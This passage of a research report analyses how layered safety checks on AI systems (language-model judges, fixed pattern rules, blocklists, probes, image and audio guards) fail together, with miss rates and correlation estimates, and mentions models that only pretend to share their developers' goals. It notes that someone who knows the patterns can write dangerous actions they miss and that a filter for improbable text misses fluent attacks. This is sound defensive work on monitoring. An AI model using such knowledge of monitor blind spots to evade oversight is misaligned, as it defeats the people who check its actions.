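n = ln P / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3. Two independent checks would score 2, and two equally accurate checks that missed exactly the same cases would score 1. Any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the patterns and one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only about 1.7. With the patterns added, the five checks missed 2 of the 560 actions and were worth about 2.8 layers, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

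These ranges count an action as missed if a check referred it to a human instead of blocking it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate rose from 1.4 per cent to 9.8 per cent when referrals counted as misses instead of catches. Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on how referrals were counted. An operator whose image filter sends uncertain pictures for review should count a referral as a catch only if somebody reviews the picture before it reaches the user.

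Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same one. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, and pairing it with each of the others gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers. Operators may therefore gain little diversity by buying a second guard from another vendor, at least if both guards are general language models.

The study also shows that improving one check can fail to improve the stack. Extra patterns for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but every group of three judges had already caught all the additional actions, so the stack caught no more than before. A blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 86 per cent of the dangerous actions caught a few that the judges had missed, but it added far less than the main rule set. A check that makes different errors from the others therefore still needs to be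 accurate to add much.

Yang does not claim to have proved that the patterns and the judges fail independently. A formal test of independence was inconclusive, and nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks. Someone who knows the patterns can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud and infrastructure services, which the patterns were not written to cover. On a collection from another research team, where every check missed most of the dangerous code, the failures of the patterns and a judge were about midway between complete overlap and independence.

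Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text also works very differently from a language model. It blocked every prompt in one kind of attack but no fluent prompts. A check that works differently from the others can therefore fail independently of them on ordinary traffic and still add no protection against someone who chooses an attack it misses.

### Which design choices should help?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a general reason to worry about shared failures. If ten safety techniques each fail independently with a probability of 0.1, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

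One theoretical study compared seven methods for making future, highly capable AI systems safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three methods that fit easily into current training practice (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model's labels to train a stronger one) were vulnerable to the same five conditions. Methods that read and alter internal representations had a different pattern of weaknesses, which supports including them in a stack. The study leaves out monitoring, so it doesn't directly cover filters. We also can't tell how often two methods would fail together just from knowing that the same condition could defeat both.

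One of their conclusions does apply to filters: a less reliable check can help more than a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with those of the other checks. Suppose the existing check misses 10 per cent of harmful cases. Adding a second that also misses 10 per cent, with a ρ of 0.5, leaves a joint miss rate of 5.5 per cent, while adding one that misses 30 per cent, with a ρ of 0, leaves 3 per cent.

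The table lists design choices that should lower the correlation, with the evidence for each.

| Design choice | What the checks no longer share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check both the request and the finished output | The material they judge | Close to independent in OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, with preset prompts |
| Combine fixed rules with a learned model | The way they judge it | Close to independent in Yang's main test of text actions, less so on outside data |
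| Use models from different companies | The developer and base model | Little benefit among Yang's language-model judges |
| Train on separate data | Gaps and labelling errors | Not isolated in these studies |
| Use separate image or audio encoders | Errors of perception | Not isolated in these studies |

The two probes in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack come closest to testing the effect of shared training data. They were trained on the same examples and read the same model. Their correlation was the highest of any pair, but it was still within the noise of the baseline.

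Both studies of stacked checks concern text, so applying their findings to images and audio is an inference. The finding about difficulty seems the most likely to hold, since pictures and recordings surely vary in how hard they are to judge. The advantage of combining fixed rules with a learned model may also extend to fingerprint matching, though only for known files. For audio, a check on the waveform and a check on the transcript should differ as OpenAI's image and prompt checks do, unless the harm is audible only in the voice.

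For multimodal systems, the most important gap in the evidence is the effect of a shared encoder, because a guard that reuses the generator's encoder is easy to build and deploy. A suitable experiment would train two guards of the same size on the same data, one with the generator's encoder and one with a different encoder, and count the harmful pictures that each guard and the generator both get wrong. Operators can already measure the overlap in their own systems by running every check on the same harmful cases, without letting an early block stop the later checks, and recording which cases all of them miss. Four counts for each mode would be enough to report that overlap in OpenAI's card.
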